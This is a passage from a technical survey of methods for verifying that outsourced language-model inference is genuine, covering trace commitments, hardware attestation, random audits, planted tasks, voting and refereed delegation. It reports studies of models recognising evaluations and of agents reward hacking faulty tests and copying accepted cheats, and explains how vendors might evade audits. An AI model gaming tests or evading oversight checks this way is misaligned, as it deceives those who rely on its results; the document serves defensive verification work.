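A vendor could save money by having a small model write the answers, then running the promised model once over the finished text to produce the fingerprints. This single pass is the same shortcut that makes replay cheap. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices reflect its costs, the pass costs half as much as honest service, and the vendor could keep most of the other half. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a vendor has no financial reason to cheat this way, because it would have to run the promised model anyway, but they still recommend combining their two methods for critical applications. Given the possible saving, a delegator should check the tokens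 as well as the fingerprints. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model on computers that the organisers did not control, also adds a sampling check to TOPLOC.

The vendor must also commit to its fingerprint before it knows what the verifier will ask. An earlier system, SVIP, requests data about a hidden state only after the reply, so a vendor can serve customers from a cheaper model and run the promised one only to answer these requests. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) closes this gap by having the vendor send a Merkle root of its fingerprints with the reply. The verifier then opens a few random positions. The method detected all 17 simulated substitutions, on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and added at most 2.1% to the running time in batches of 32. A vendor can still pass by running the promised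 model alongside the cheaper one, but in Liu's test this took 97% as long as honest service.

#### Who performs the replay

Replay depends on trusting the party that runs it. If vendors are usually honest, a paid verifier can skip the work, report that everything matched and almost always be right. VeriLLM, which Wang and colleagues designed for networks of independent computers, therefore makes verifiers commit to the hidden states they computed. It then picks random positions at which each verifier must reveal its numbers. It also makes generating and checking tasks look alike, so that a computer cannot easily tell which it is doing.

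In this design, a single honest verifier can expose a false result by pointing to committed numbers that do not match. If the vendor disputes the finding, the parties can fall back on a zero-knowledge proof.

### Opening one path through the trace

In all these methods, someone has to run the whole model again. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid this by checking a tiny part of the original calculation. The verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, and the protocol works as follows:

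1. The vendor runs the model, keeps the trace, and sends the output with a Merkle root of the trace.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, which selects one number in the output layer.
3. The vendor opens that number, all the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the number from these inputs.
4. The challenge then selects one of the inputs, and the two repeat the check one layer further back until they reach the prompt, which the verifier knows.

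The verifier accepts if every number on the path is correct. It follows a path because checking isolated numbers would often miss a swapped model. Related models produce similar values in early layers and differ mainly in later ones, so a randomly chosen number from an early layer may look correct even when the output is wrong.

On Llama-2-7B, the vendor took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof on the same machine. Checking took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The vendor's proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. The trace in this test had only 64 rows per table, apparently one for each token, so a 4,000-token contract would take longer.

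#### A weaker guarantee

The test gains this speed by weakening soundness. Anchuri and colleagues can argue formally only that it catches a vendor that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. Their argument assumes that models with different outputs also have clearly different traces, and that a random path reveals the difference. They tested both assumptions by comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was made from. The average deviation grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and every path showed a measurable difference.

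A more determined vendor could run a cheaper model and then forge a trace to match the promised model. The researchers tried to do this by gradient descent, adjusting the numbers step by step to reduce the deviation. Across about 3.5 million paths, the deviation never fell below 0.373. These attacks failed, but a better one may exist.

The protocol offers almost no protection against a vendor that changes a single number. If a layer has N numbers, a random path passes through the altered one with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding the change. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths could take up to 10 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights, so the protocol suits open-weight models better than secret ones.

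### Testing a model from outside

Many delegators don't have the model's weights, and their vendors won't send extra data. They can still send test prompts and compare the replies with those from a service they trust, such as the model developer's own.

Some tests of this kind need a lot of text. The rank-based uniformity test, which Karvonen and colleagues describe, takes one reply from the vendor for each prompt and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the vendor's reply among them by probability. If the vendor is running the same model, the ranks are spread evenly over many prompts. The test still does not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

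In July 2026 Bruckner showed that single-word answers can identify a model. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each is biased towards different answers. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. His full test uses ten such questions in four languages and compares the vendor's distribution of answers to each question with the trusted service's.

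In Bruckner's study of 165 models, the equal error rate, at which the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language (about 600 queries). It rose to 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one. An audit costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents.

With such error rates, a failed test is a reason to investigate but not proof of fraud. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vendors have swapped the model. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test flags about 46 of them, but also about 69 of the 950 honest ones. The test is also less accurate when the trusted reference comes from a different provider (the AUC falls from 0.971 to 0.880), because serving software affects the answers.

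Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit so that vendors can't recognise the test. There are countless ways to ask for a random colour, but he has not tested whether rewording changes the distributions. He also excluded models that always reason before they answer, so the results may not apply to a job that depends on long reasoning. A vendor that passes could still send the 1,000 contracts to a cheaper model, because the test only covers how it answers short questions.

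#### Hiding the test inside the job

The delegator can avoid this last problem by placing the test in the real prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the delegator inserts three random "sentinel" tokens at random positions, then encrypts the whole prompt so that the vendor can still run the model on it. The delegator also sets the attention rules so that the sentinels and the real text do not affect each other. A trusted party has already published the model's scores for many sentinel sequences, so the delegator only has to compare the vendor's sentinel scores with the published ones.

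A single step of fine-tuning is easy to distinguish from rounding, because it changed the sentinel scores by at least 471, while rounding changed them by at most 10.91 in total. But the vendor could process only part of the prompt and hope that part contains all three sentinels. If it skips one random token of a 3,000-token contract, a single check misses this about 999 times in 1,000, although skipping one token saves the vendor almost no computation.

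Encryption takes the most computation. With one encryption method, a variant of the protocol was about 15 times faster than the zero-knowledge system Pal and colleagues compared it with, but FlashProve has since made zero-knowledge proofs much faster.

A vendor willing to be audited could instead add a hidden signal to its output. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each model a secret set of preferred words for the short reasoning summary that accompanies an answer. An auditor who knows the set counts those words to check which model wrote the summary. This doesn't check the answer itself, so a vendor could write the summary with the promised model and the answer with another.

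### Trusted hardware

Some processors can produce a report, called a remote attestation, that lets an outsider check which program they are running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the machine whose memory the operator cannot normally read or change. The report relies on a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and publishes a certificate for its public key.

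1. The delegator sends a fresh random number, which prevents the vendor from reusing an old report.
2. The chip measures the software by hashing the code that it loaded, such as the operating system and the serving program. It signs a report that contains this hash, the delegator's random number, and a public key that the program has just created.
3. The delegator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks the random number and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
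4. The delegator encrypts the contract with the program's public key, so that only the program in the report can read it. The program returns its answer over the same protected connection.

Language models run mainly on GPUs, which need their own protection. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can produce attestation reports, and the program on the main processor checks the GPU's report before sending it any data. The program also has to hash the model's weights and include the result in its own report, because a hash of the software alone does not identify the model it loads.

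This takes far less computation than a proof. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. For the contract job, a 7% slowdown would add about $1.10, compared with the earlier estimate of $800 for a proof at 50 times overhead. But the benchmark only covered models of up to 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about forty times larger and has to run on many GPUs, and protecting the traffic between them may slow it down more.

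Attestation can cover random sampling and closed models, and the vendor doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. But it shows only which program ran, and that program may have bugs. If Anthropic had attested its servers in August 2025, the reports would have been valid even for the software affected by the compiler bug. The delegator also needs to know what the expected hash stands for. An auditor can read open-source code, build the program and publish its hash, but if the software is closed, the delegator has to trust the vendor's description.

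The delegator must also trust the companies that make the processor and the GPU, because anyone who obtains a signing key can produce false reports. Wang and colleagues object that this concentrates trust in a few manufacturers, and that side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses, can leak secrets from the protected area. People with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat its protections, and the vendor being checked often has that access.

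## Random audits, planted tasks and penalties

A delegator can check a few randomly chosen answers in full and draw a conclusion about the rest. This makes it practical to use checks that would be too much work to run on every answer, such as a replay of the model, a proof, or a careful reading by a person.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of the answers in a batch would fail the full check. One randomly chosen answer passes with probability 1 − f, and k independently chosen answers all pass with probability (1 − f)^k. The delegator therefore finds at least one bad answer with probability

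1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the 1,000 contract answers would fail, checking 59 at random finds at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. The probability would be almost the same for a million contracts with the same failure rate. Rarer cheating takes more checks, and at a 1% failure rate the agent needs about 299 to reach 95%. If only one of the 1,000 answers is bad, 59 checks have just a 6% chance of finding it, and the agent would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance.

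The agent must draw its sample only after the vendor has returned or committed to all the answers, as with the random column in Freivalds' test.

At the prices given earlier, replaying 59 contracts costs about 47 cents and checks whether the promised model produced the answers. A human reviewer charges $590 to check the same contracts for wrong answers, but will probably find one or two even if the vendor is honest, because the promised model gets 3% wrong. If the owner rejects the batch when the reviewer finds five or more errors, they will reject an honest batch about 3% of the time and catch a vendor that secretly used a model with a 10% error rate about 72% of the time.

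### Making cheating unprofitable

Suppose cheating saves the vendor s per task, the delegator audits a share a of the tasks, and a vendor whose cheating comes to light ends up F worse off than if it had been honest. Its expected gain from cheating on one task is

(1 − a) × s − a × F

Cheating loses the vendor money on average when the audit rate a is greater than s/(s + F), where s is what the vendor saves by cheating on one answer and F is the penalty for each cheated answer that an audit exposes. If F is 99 times s, any audit rate above 1% makes cheating unprofitable. In the contract job, if a vendor that saves one cent per contract lost 99 cents for each exposed cheat, the agent would need to audit slightly more than ten contracts. Ten checks expose a vendor that cheats on 5% of the contracts only about 40% of the time, so deterring cheating takes fewer checks than reliably detecting it.

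The penalty can be a fine, a forfeited deposit or lost business. A vendor that expects to earn $50 a year from this agent already has more than 99 cents to lose, provided the agent really would stop using it.

If an audit catches a bad answer only with probability d, the product a × d has to exceed s/(s + F). In *TAO* (2025), a system for settling disputes over neural-network results, d is 0.999 in one example, so auditing 5% of results catches a bad one with probability 4.995%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks only a random sample of a model's layers. In one setting for a 70-billion-parameter model, the check catches a single invalid part with probability 3/161, or less than 2%. The penalty then has to be more than 53.7 times the gain from cheating even if the delegator audits everything, and more than 537 times the gain if it audits 10%.

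Some networks of independent computers already run AI models under such rules. One of them, Gonka, checks 1–10% of tasks, according to its *Glossary*, and checks hosts with good reputations less often. By the formula above, a penalty of 9 times the saving is enough when 10% of tasks are checked, but at 1% the penalty must be 99 times the saving. Losing a good reputation can be part of that penalty, because the host then faces more checks.

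Hosts also deposit the network's own coins. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, a host's weight determines its share of the rewards, and a fifth of that weight needs no deposit. The network takes coins for invalid results at most once per epoch, which lasts about 23 hours. After the first such penalty, a host can therefore keep cheating until the epoch ends without losing more of its deposit, although it may still lose rewards.

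### What weakens the deterrent

#### Limited liability

A vendor cannot lose more than it owns, and an anonymous one usually cannot lose more than its deposit. Many networks take, or "slash", only part of the deposit for each offence. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) lists a network called Sertn AVS with an audit rate of 0.5% and a slashing share of 10%. The expected penalty for cheating on one query is therefore 0.05% of the deposit, so the deposit must be at least 2,000 times what the vendor saves by cheating on that query.

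That is still not quite enough if the provider answers many queries. Each penalty shrinks the deposit from which later penalties are taken, while the provider saves just as much by cheating on each query. Shang and colleagues show that if the deposit only just meets the condition at the start, constant cheating is profitable. The extra deposit needed depends on how long providers stay. With 1% audits, 20% slashing and a 95% chance that the provider stays for another round (about a day), the deposit has to be at least 3.8% larger. If that chance is 99%, their formula gives about 20%.

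Their own design audits a provider more often when its output looks suspicious and takes a larger share from providers with a bad record. It also keeps a deposit at risk for some time after the provider asks to leave, so nobody can cheat and then withdraw. In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, the design cut the profit from the strongest cheating strategies by 31% to 54%. Gonka holds a departing host's deposit for one epoch by default, so an audit has to finish within about a day, before the deposit is released.

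#### New identities

A vendor that has lost its reputation can come back under a new name. Reputation deters cheating only if a new identity costs more than the old reputation was worth. A network can charge for registration, or demand larger deposits and more checks from newcomers, but these measures also burden honest newcomers.

#### False accusations

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would solve shrinking penalties, but replays of language models are noisy, so an honest vendor can fail a check. Suppose the delegator audits 1% of answers, the check wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers it audits, and each flag costs the vendor a $1,000 deposit. An honest vendor then loses an average of 10 cents per answer, six times what it charges for a contract. A second check helps only if its errors are independent of the first's, and a rounding difference between two types of GPU will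 probably appear in both checks.

*EigenAI* (2026) avoids most of this noise by making the model's output exactly reproducible. Its small random audits carry no penalty. If someone formally disputes a result, a committee reruns the model and compares the outputs byte by byte. The vendor loses part of its deposit only if a large majority of the committee, such as two thirds, finds a mismatch.

#### A gain from one particular wrong answer

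Suppose a supplier offers the vendor $10,000 to report that its contract cannot be ended early. At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $990,000 to deter the vendor. If the vendor has only a $10,000 deposit to lose, the owner must check that contract with a probability above 50%. The audit rate should therefore rise with the value of the contracts, and the owner should check the most valuable ones every time.

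Even this assumes that the vendor decides by comparing the fine with what it saves by cheating. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2013) also considers malicious contractors, who return wrong results on purpose. A fine larger than the saving may not deter them.

### Planted tasks with known answers

A delegator can mix in tasks it already has the answers to, instead of checking answers afterwards. The idea predates language models. Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home split large computations among many people's machines. Commercial versions paid participants, which gave them a reason to claim credit for work they had not done.

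*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed a defence against cheating in large searches. Each participant applies a function to every input in its assigned range and reports any input that produces one of several target outputs. The function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, like a hash. The organiser secretly picks a few inputs from the range, computes their outputs and adds these to the targets. A participant cannot tell the planted targets from the real ones, so it has to search for all of them. With ten planted inputs, a participant that searches only half its range has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding them all. A participant that knew the number of planted inputs could stop once it had found them, so the organiser also adds decoy targets that match no input.

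The owner could plant 59 contracts whose answers a lawyer has already confirmed. This adds about 94 cents to the vendor's bill, and the owner can spread the cost of the lawyer over several vendors. But a planted contract exposes cheating only if the vendor's answer is wrong. Since 600 of the 1,000 answers are "no", a vendor that always replied "no" would get 60% right without reading anything. The best contracts to plant have a well-hidden termination right that the promised model finds and cheaper models miss.

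#### Telling planted tasks from real ones

Planted tasks, like published test questions, fail if the vendor can recognise them. Golle and Mironov's scheme hides them mathematically, but a planted contract has no comparable protection, and language models have become good at spotting tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. The experiment does not show that models look for tests unprompted or behave differently when they find one. That limits its relevance to a model's own honesty, but a cost-cutting vendor can ask a model whether each incoming request is a test.

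Purpose-written tests are especially easy for a model to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". If planted contracts were as easy to recognise, a vendor could send everything that looked like a test to the promised model and about 95% of the real contracts to a cheap one. At the 98.9% rate, it would recognise all 59 planted contracts about half the time.

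Making an artificial test more convincing is hard. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), models compared simulated safety tests with real conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the simulated one as more realistic in 2% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 in 1%. After another model had repeatedly revised each step of the test, the figures rose to 7% and 6%. A model that could not tell the difference would pick the simulated one in about 50% of pairs.

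Planted tasks work better when they are built from real material. Williams and colleagues also built tests by taking the openings of past conversations and letting the model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real use. The owner of the contracts can likewise plant real contracts from earlier batches, once a person has confirmed the answers. A vendor that keeps records would recognise a repeat, so each contract should go to a given vendor only once. Random audits avoid the risk of recognition because the delegator chooses the sample after the work is done.

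### Paying the checkers

A hired checker has less incentive to find mistakes than an owner, who benefits directly from finding them. *opML* (2024) models a checker that pays C for each check, earns a reward R for exposing a false result, and loses L if nobody exposes a false result. Checking pays only if the probability of cheating is above C/(R + L). Suppose checking a result by replaying it costs 0.8 cents and the reward is $1. A hired checker that loses nothing from a missed error will stop checking once fewer than 0.8% of results are false. An owner who would lose $500 should keep checking until fewer than about 1 in 60,000 are false.

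If the vendor is honest, checkers can safely skip the work, but once they do, the vendor can cheat. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that if honest work always passes and checking costs something, no system of rewards and penalties can create a stable outcome in which the vendor is always honest and the checker always checks. In opML, the two sides settle into a mix of some cheating and some checking.

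One remedy is to plant errors for the checkers to find. If the organiser plants a false result in 5% of the checks and pays 16 cents for each one found, the expected reward just covers the 0.8-cent replay, however honest the vendors are. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) similarly suggests ensuring that some transactions on the Ethereum blockchain are invalid, because the problem gets worse when fewer are.

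Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with peer prediction, which pays checkers according to how their reports compare. Suppose one result in ten contains a planted error. Two checkers each earn 1 cent if both report "clean" and 9 cents if both report "wrong", and each loses 9 cents if they disagree. If one checker is honest and the other always reports "clean", the second earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 cents. If both are honest, each earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 cents, or 1 cent after paying 0.8 cents for a replay. But two checkers can also earn 1 cent each without doing any work if they agree to always report "clean". An organiser that knows which errors it planted can expose them. In a network without a trusted organiser, payments can depend only on the reports, so Zhao and colleagues set the payments to withstand a limited amount of collusion.

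A network can also require checkers to prove they did the work. In the storage network analysed in *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025), auditors earn a fixed reward for each audit they report as successful. The network inspects some of these reports at random, and an auditor that cannot produce the matching proof loses part of its deposit. For language models, Wang and colleagues make checkers commit to hidden states for the same purpose.

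How checkers are paid affects both their effort and their bias. EigenAI gives challengers and committee members part of a cheating vendor's deposit, so they earn little from this source when cheating is rare. TAO pays its committee a fixed fee whatever the verdict, which removes the financial incentive to convict but does not by itself reward careful work.

Penalties for checkers can be too small or too large. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates auditors who vote on whether add-ons for AI agents are safe and pay a penalty when they disagree with the committee's final verdict. With a penalty coefficient of 1.5, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made a profit, and the study settles on a coefficient of 2. Much larger penalties would lead honest auditors to avoid difficult cases, where they are most likely to disagree with the majority.

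## Voting among models and refereed disputes

A delegator can give the same task to several subcontractors and compare the results. If the subcontractors use different models, the delegator can take the majority answer, hoping that the models rarely make the same mistake. If the subcontractors all promised to run the same computation, different results mean that at least one of them did not, and the delegator can find out which one with very little work by using a procedure called refereed delegation.

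### What a majority vote removes

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Now suppose that all three fail together on 6% of the questions, perhaps because some contracts word the termination right in an unusual way. Each model still errs 10% of the time overall, so on the other 94% of questions it errs with probability (0.10 − 0.06)/0.94, or about 4.26%. If these remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

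0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.0426² × 0.9574 + 0.0426³) ≈ 0.06 + 0.005 = 6.5%

The vote removes most of the errors that one model makes alone, but none of those that all three share. Adding more voters would not help much. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In this example, that share is 6%.

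Running three models at the same price on the 1,000 contracts costs $48. If each model gets 3% wrong and their errors are independent, the majority gets between two and three contracts wrong, and the expected loss falls from $15,000 to about $1,300. If the models share 60% of their errors, as in the example above, about 18 wrong answers remain and the expected loss is $9,200, only slightly less than the human reviewer's fee.

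A common rule of thumb is that N votes are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes count as only about ten.

Committees of three voters with the same error rate and the same correlation between pairs can still differ in how often the majority is wrong. That probability is three times the chance that a given pair errs together, minus twice the chance that all three do. In the example, a given pair errs together on about 6.2% of questions and all three on 6.0%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model in which questions range gradually from easy to hard. With the same error rate and the same overlap between pairs, all three voters then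 err together on only 4.7% of questions, but the majority is wrong on 9.2%, because the paired errors are spread over more questions. A delegator should therefore test the whole committee on questions with known answers.

The same paper measured trading signals from language models. Three calls, each right about 60% of the time, would have produced a correct majority 64.9% of the time if they had been independent. The majority was actually correct 59.9% of the time, and the three votes were equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones.

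### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

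More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the first dataset, agreement between two models was 2.2 percentage points higher when they came from the same company, and 5.5 points higher with an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy. Buying models from three companies therefore does not reliably make their errors independent, especially if all three sell leading models.

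Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper traces some of this agreement to flaws in the questions, so the models may sometimes have been right and the answer key wrong.

Legal questions are closer to the contract job. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

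The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored about 75% on average, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. But if the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models of that average accuracy would have scored about 98%. The models also had to answer from memory, and some questions depended on recent rulings or documents they had not seen. In the contract job, each model receives the full text, which should remove this source of shared errors.

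With yes-or-no questions, any two wrong answers to a question are the same, so it only matters whether models fail on the same items. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this with 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, maths solutions, programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They treat each vote as showing whether a hidden score is above or below a cut-off, and estimate the correlation between two voters' scores. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. The median was 1.00 between repeated samples from one model, and taking a majority of three samples hardly reduced the loss.

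In their simplest model, where all voters are equally accurate and equally correlated, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is one voter's accuracy, ρ the correlation of the hidden scores and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this gives about 14%. A single voter errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove less than a third of the errors.

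### Choosing the voters and the rule

These measurements are a reason not to ask one model three times. Giving each attempt a different instruction does not solve the problem either. *Model Capability Dominates* describes voters that each followed a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concludes that the model's accuracy matters far more than the variety of strategies.

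If several of the available models belong to one family, *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends voting within each family first and then among the families. Otherwise, five near-copies can outvote two models that independently reached a different answer. The method does not help when all families are the same size, and it can do harm if most families are wrong.

The owner of the contracts could use the 200 test contracts with known answers to check whether the models make the same errors. At a 3% error rate, each model gets only about six wrong, which is too few to estimate the overlap precisely. But if three models miss the same six contracts, a vote among them clearly adds little accuracy. The owner should not use another model to supply the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks their mistakes as correct when it makes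 the same ones.

A simple majority is not always the best rule. Li and Hai set the number of votes needed for approval according to the loss caused by each kind of error, which reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a majority. About four fifths of the reduction came from weighing these losses, and the rest from accounting for correlation. In the contract job, a false "yes" is much easier to expose than a false "no", so the agent should read the cited clause whenever any of the three models outputs "yes".

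### Why subcontractors should not see each other's work

Models that make different mistakes when working alone can stop being independent if they see each other's answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong result. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade reward hacking, and an agent cheated if it used reward hacking to pass the faulty test.

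When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty. In a further experiment, Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

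Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

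Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with none of it labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

The results also depend on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The rates may therefore not apply to reading contracts.

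If the rates Vaid measured did apply, sharing work among the agents would cancel the benefit of a vote. Three agents that each cheat 7% of the time would produce a cheating majority in about 1.4% of cases if they worked separately. If two of them first saw the third's work labeled "accepted", the figure would be about 7%, no better than for a single agent.

A delegator should collect all the answers before it shows any of them to another subcontractor. This prevents a subcontractor from copying an answer instead of doing the work. If the subcontractors publish their answers where the others can read them, each can first send a single hash of its answer, its name and a random number, and reveal all three only when every hash has arrived. Without the random number, anyone could identify a short answer such as "yes" by hashing likely answers and comparing the results. Including the name prevents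 a subcontractor from copying another's hash and later repeating what the other reveals.

Starting a new agent for each task is also safer. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

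### Voting on which model ran

When most servers are honest, comparing their answers can also help check whether each one ran the model it was supposed to run. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for Gaia, a network of independent computers. Validators ask all computers in a group the same questions and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A computer whose embeddings are far from the rest is probably running a different model.

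Yuan and colleagues had three models answer 20 factual questions 25 times each. They report that the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. But their formulas sum the distance over the 1,536 numbers that represent each answer but average the scatter over them, which inflates the ratio by the square root of 1,536, or about 39. On the same scale, the distance is only 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter. Averaging 25 answers reduces the scatter to a fifth, which is enough to separate these three models, but a single answer would often be ambiguous. The test did not cover subtler changes such as quantization. If most of a group runs the wrong model, this method will flag the computers running the right one.

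### How a referee settles a dispute

Refereed delegation needs only one honest server. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs. Two servers run the same program, and the delegator accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, there must be a first step at which they started from the same values and got different ones. The referee, who can be the delegator, only has to find and repeat that step.

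Suppose a program starts with 1 and runs eight steps, each of which doubles the number and adds 1. Server A returns 511 and server B returns 507.

1. The referee asks for the value after step 4. Both servers say 31, so they first differ somewhere in steps 5 to 8.
2. It asks for the value after step 6. A says 127 and B says 126, which leaves steps 5 and 6.
3. It asks for the value after step 5. Both say 63, so the dispute is about step 6.
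4. The referee computes 2 × 63 + 1 = 127 and accepts A's result.

Each question halves the disputed stretch. In a program with 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, the stretch shrinks to 524,288 steps after the first question and to a single step after 20. Doubling the length of the program adds only one question.

In a real program the values after a step can fill gigabytes, so the servers send hashes of them instead. The servers must also commit to their whole traces before the first question, or a dishonest server could change its claimed trace as the search narrows.

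Anchuri and colleagues adapt this search to neural networks. Each entry of the committed trace contains one intermediate value and a hash of all the values before it, so two servers that agree on an entry also agree on everything that led to it. When the search ends, the referee recomputes one value from inputs that both servers accept and weights that match a public commitment. They prove that the referee always accepts the correct result if at least one server is honest and nobody can break the hash function.

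This guarantee holds even if a bribed vendor changes the answer for only one contract. But if the supplier bribes both vendors and they return the same false "no", there is no dispute and the agent accepts the answer. The vendors must also be independent, because two companies that rent the same data centre can suffer the same fault or break-in.

### Verde and reproducible arithmetic

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Training is the harder case because a run can have many thousands of steps, and each step changes all the weights. Hashing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, together with the extra data that training needs, takes about 15 seconds, which would be too slow to do after every step.

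The servers therefore save and hash their state only at intervals. In a dispute, each sends its list of hashes, and the referee finds the first interval in which the lists diverge. The servers rerun that interval, saving their state more often, and repeat this until the dispute is narrowed to a single training step. With 20 saved states at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training. With 100, they rerun about 1%, but the saved states of the 8-billion-parameter model take up several terabytes.

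A single training step is still too large for the referee, so the second phase searches inside it. The servers list every operation in the step, such as a matrix product, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ, and there are three possible cases:

- If the servers name different operations or connect them differently, the referee compares the entry with the agreed design of the model.
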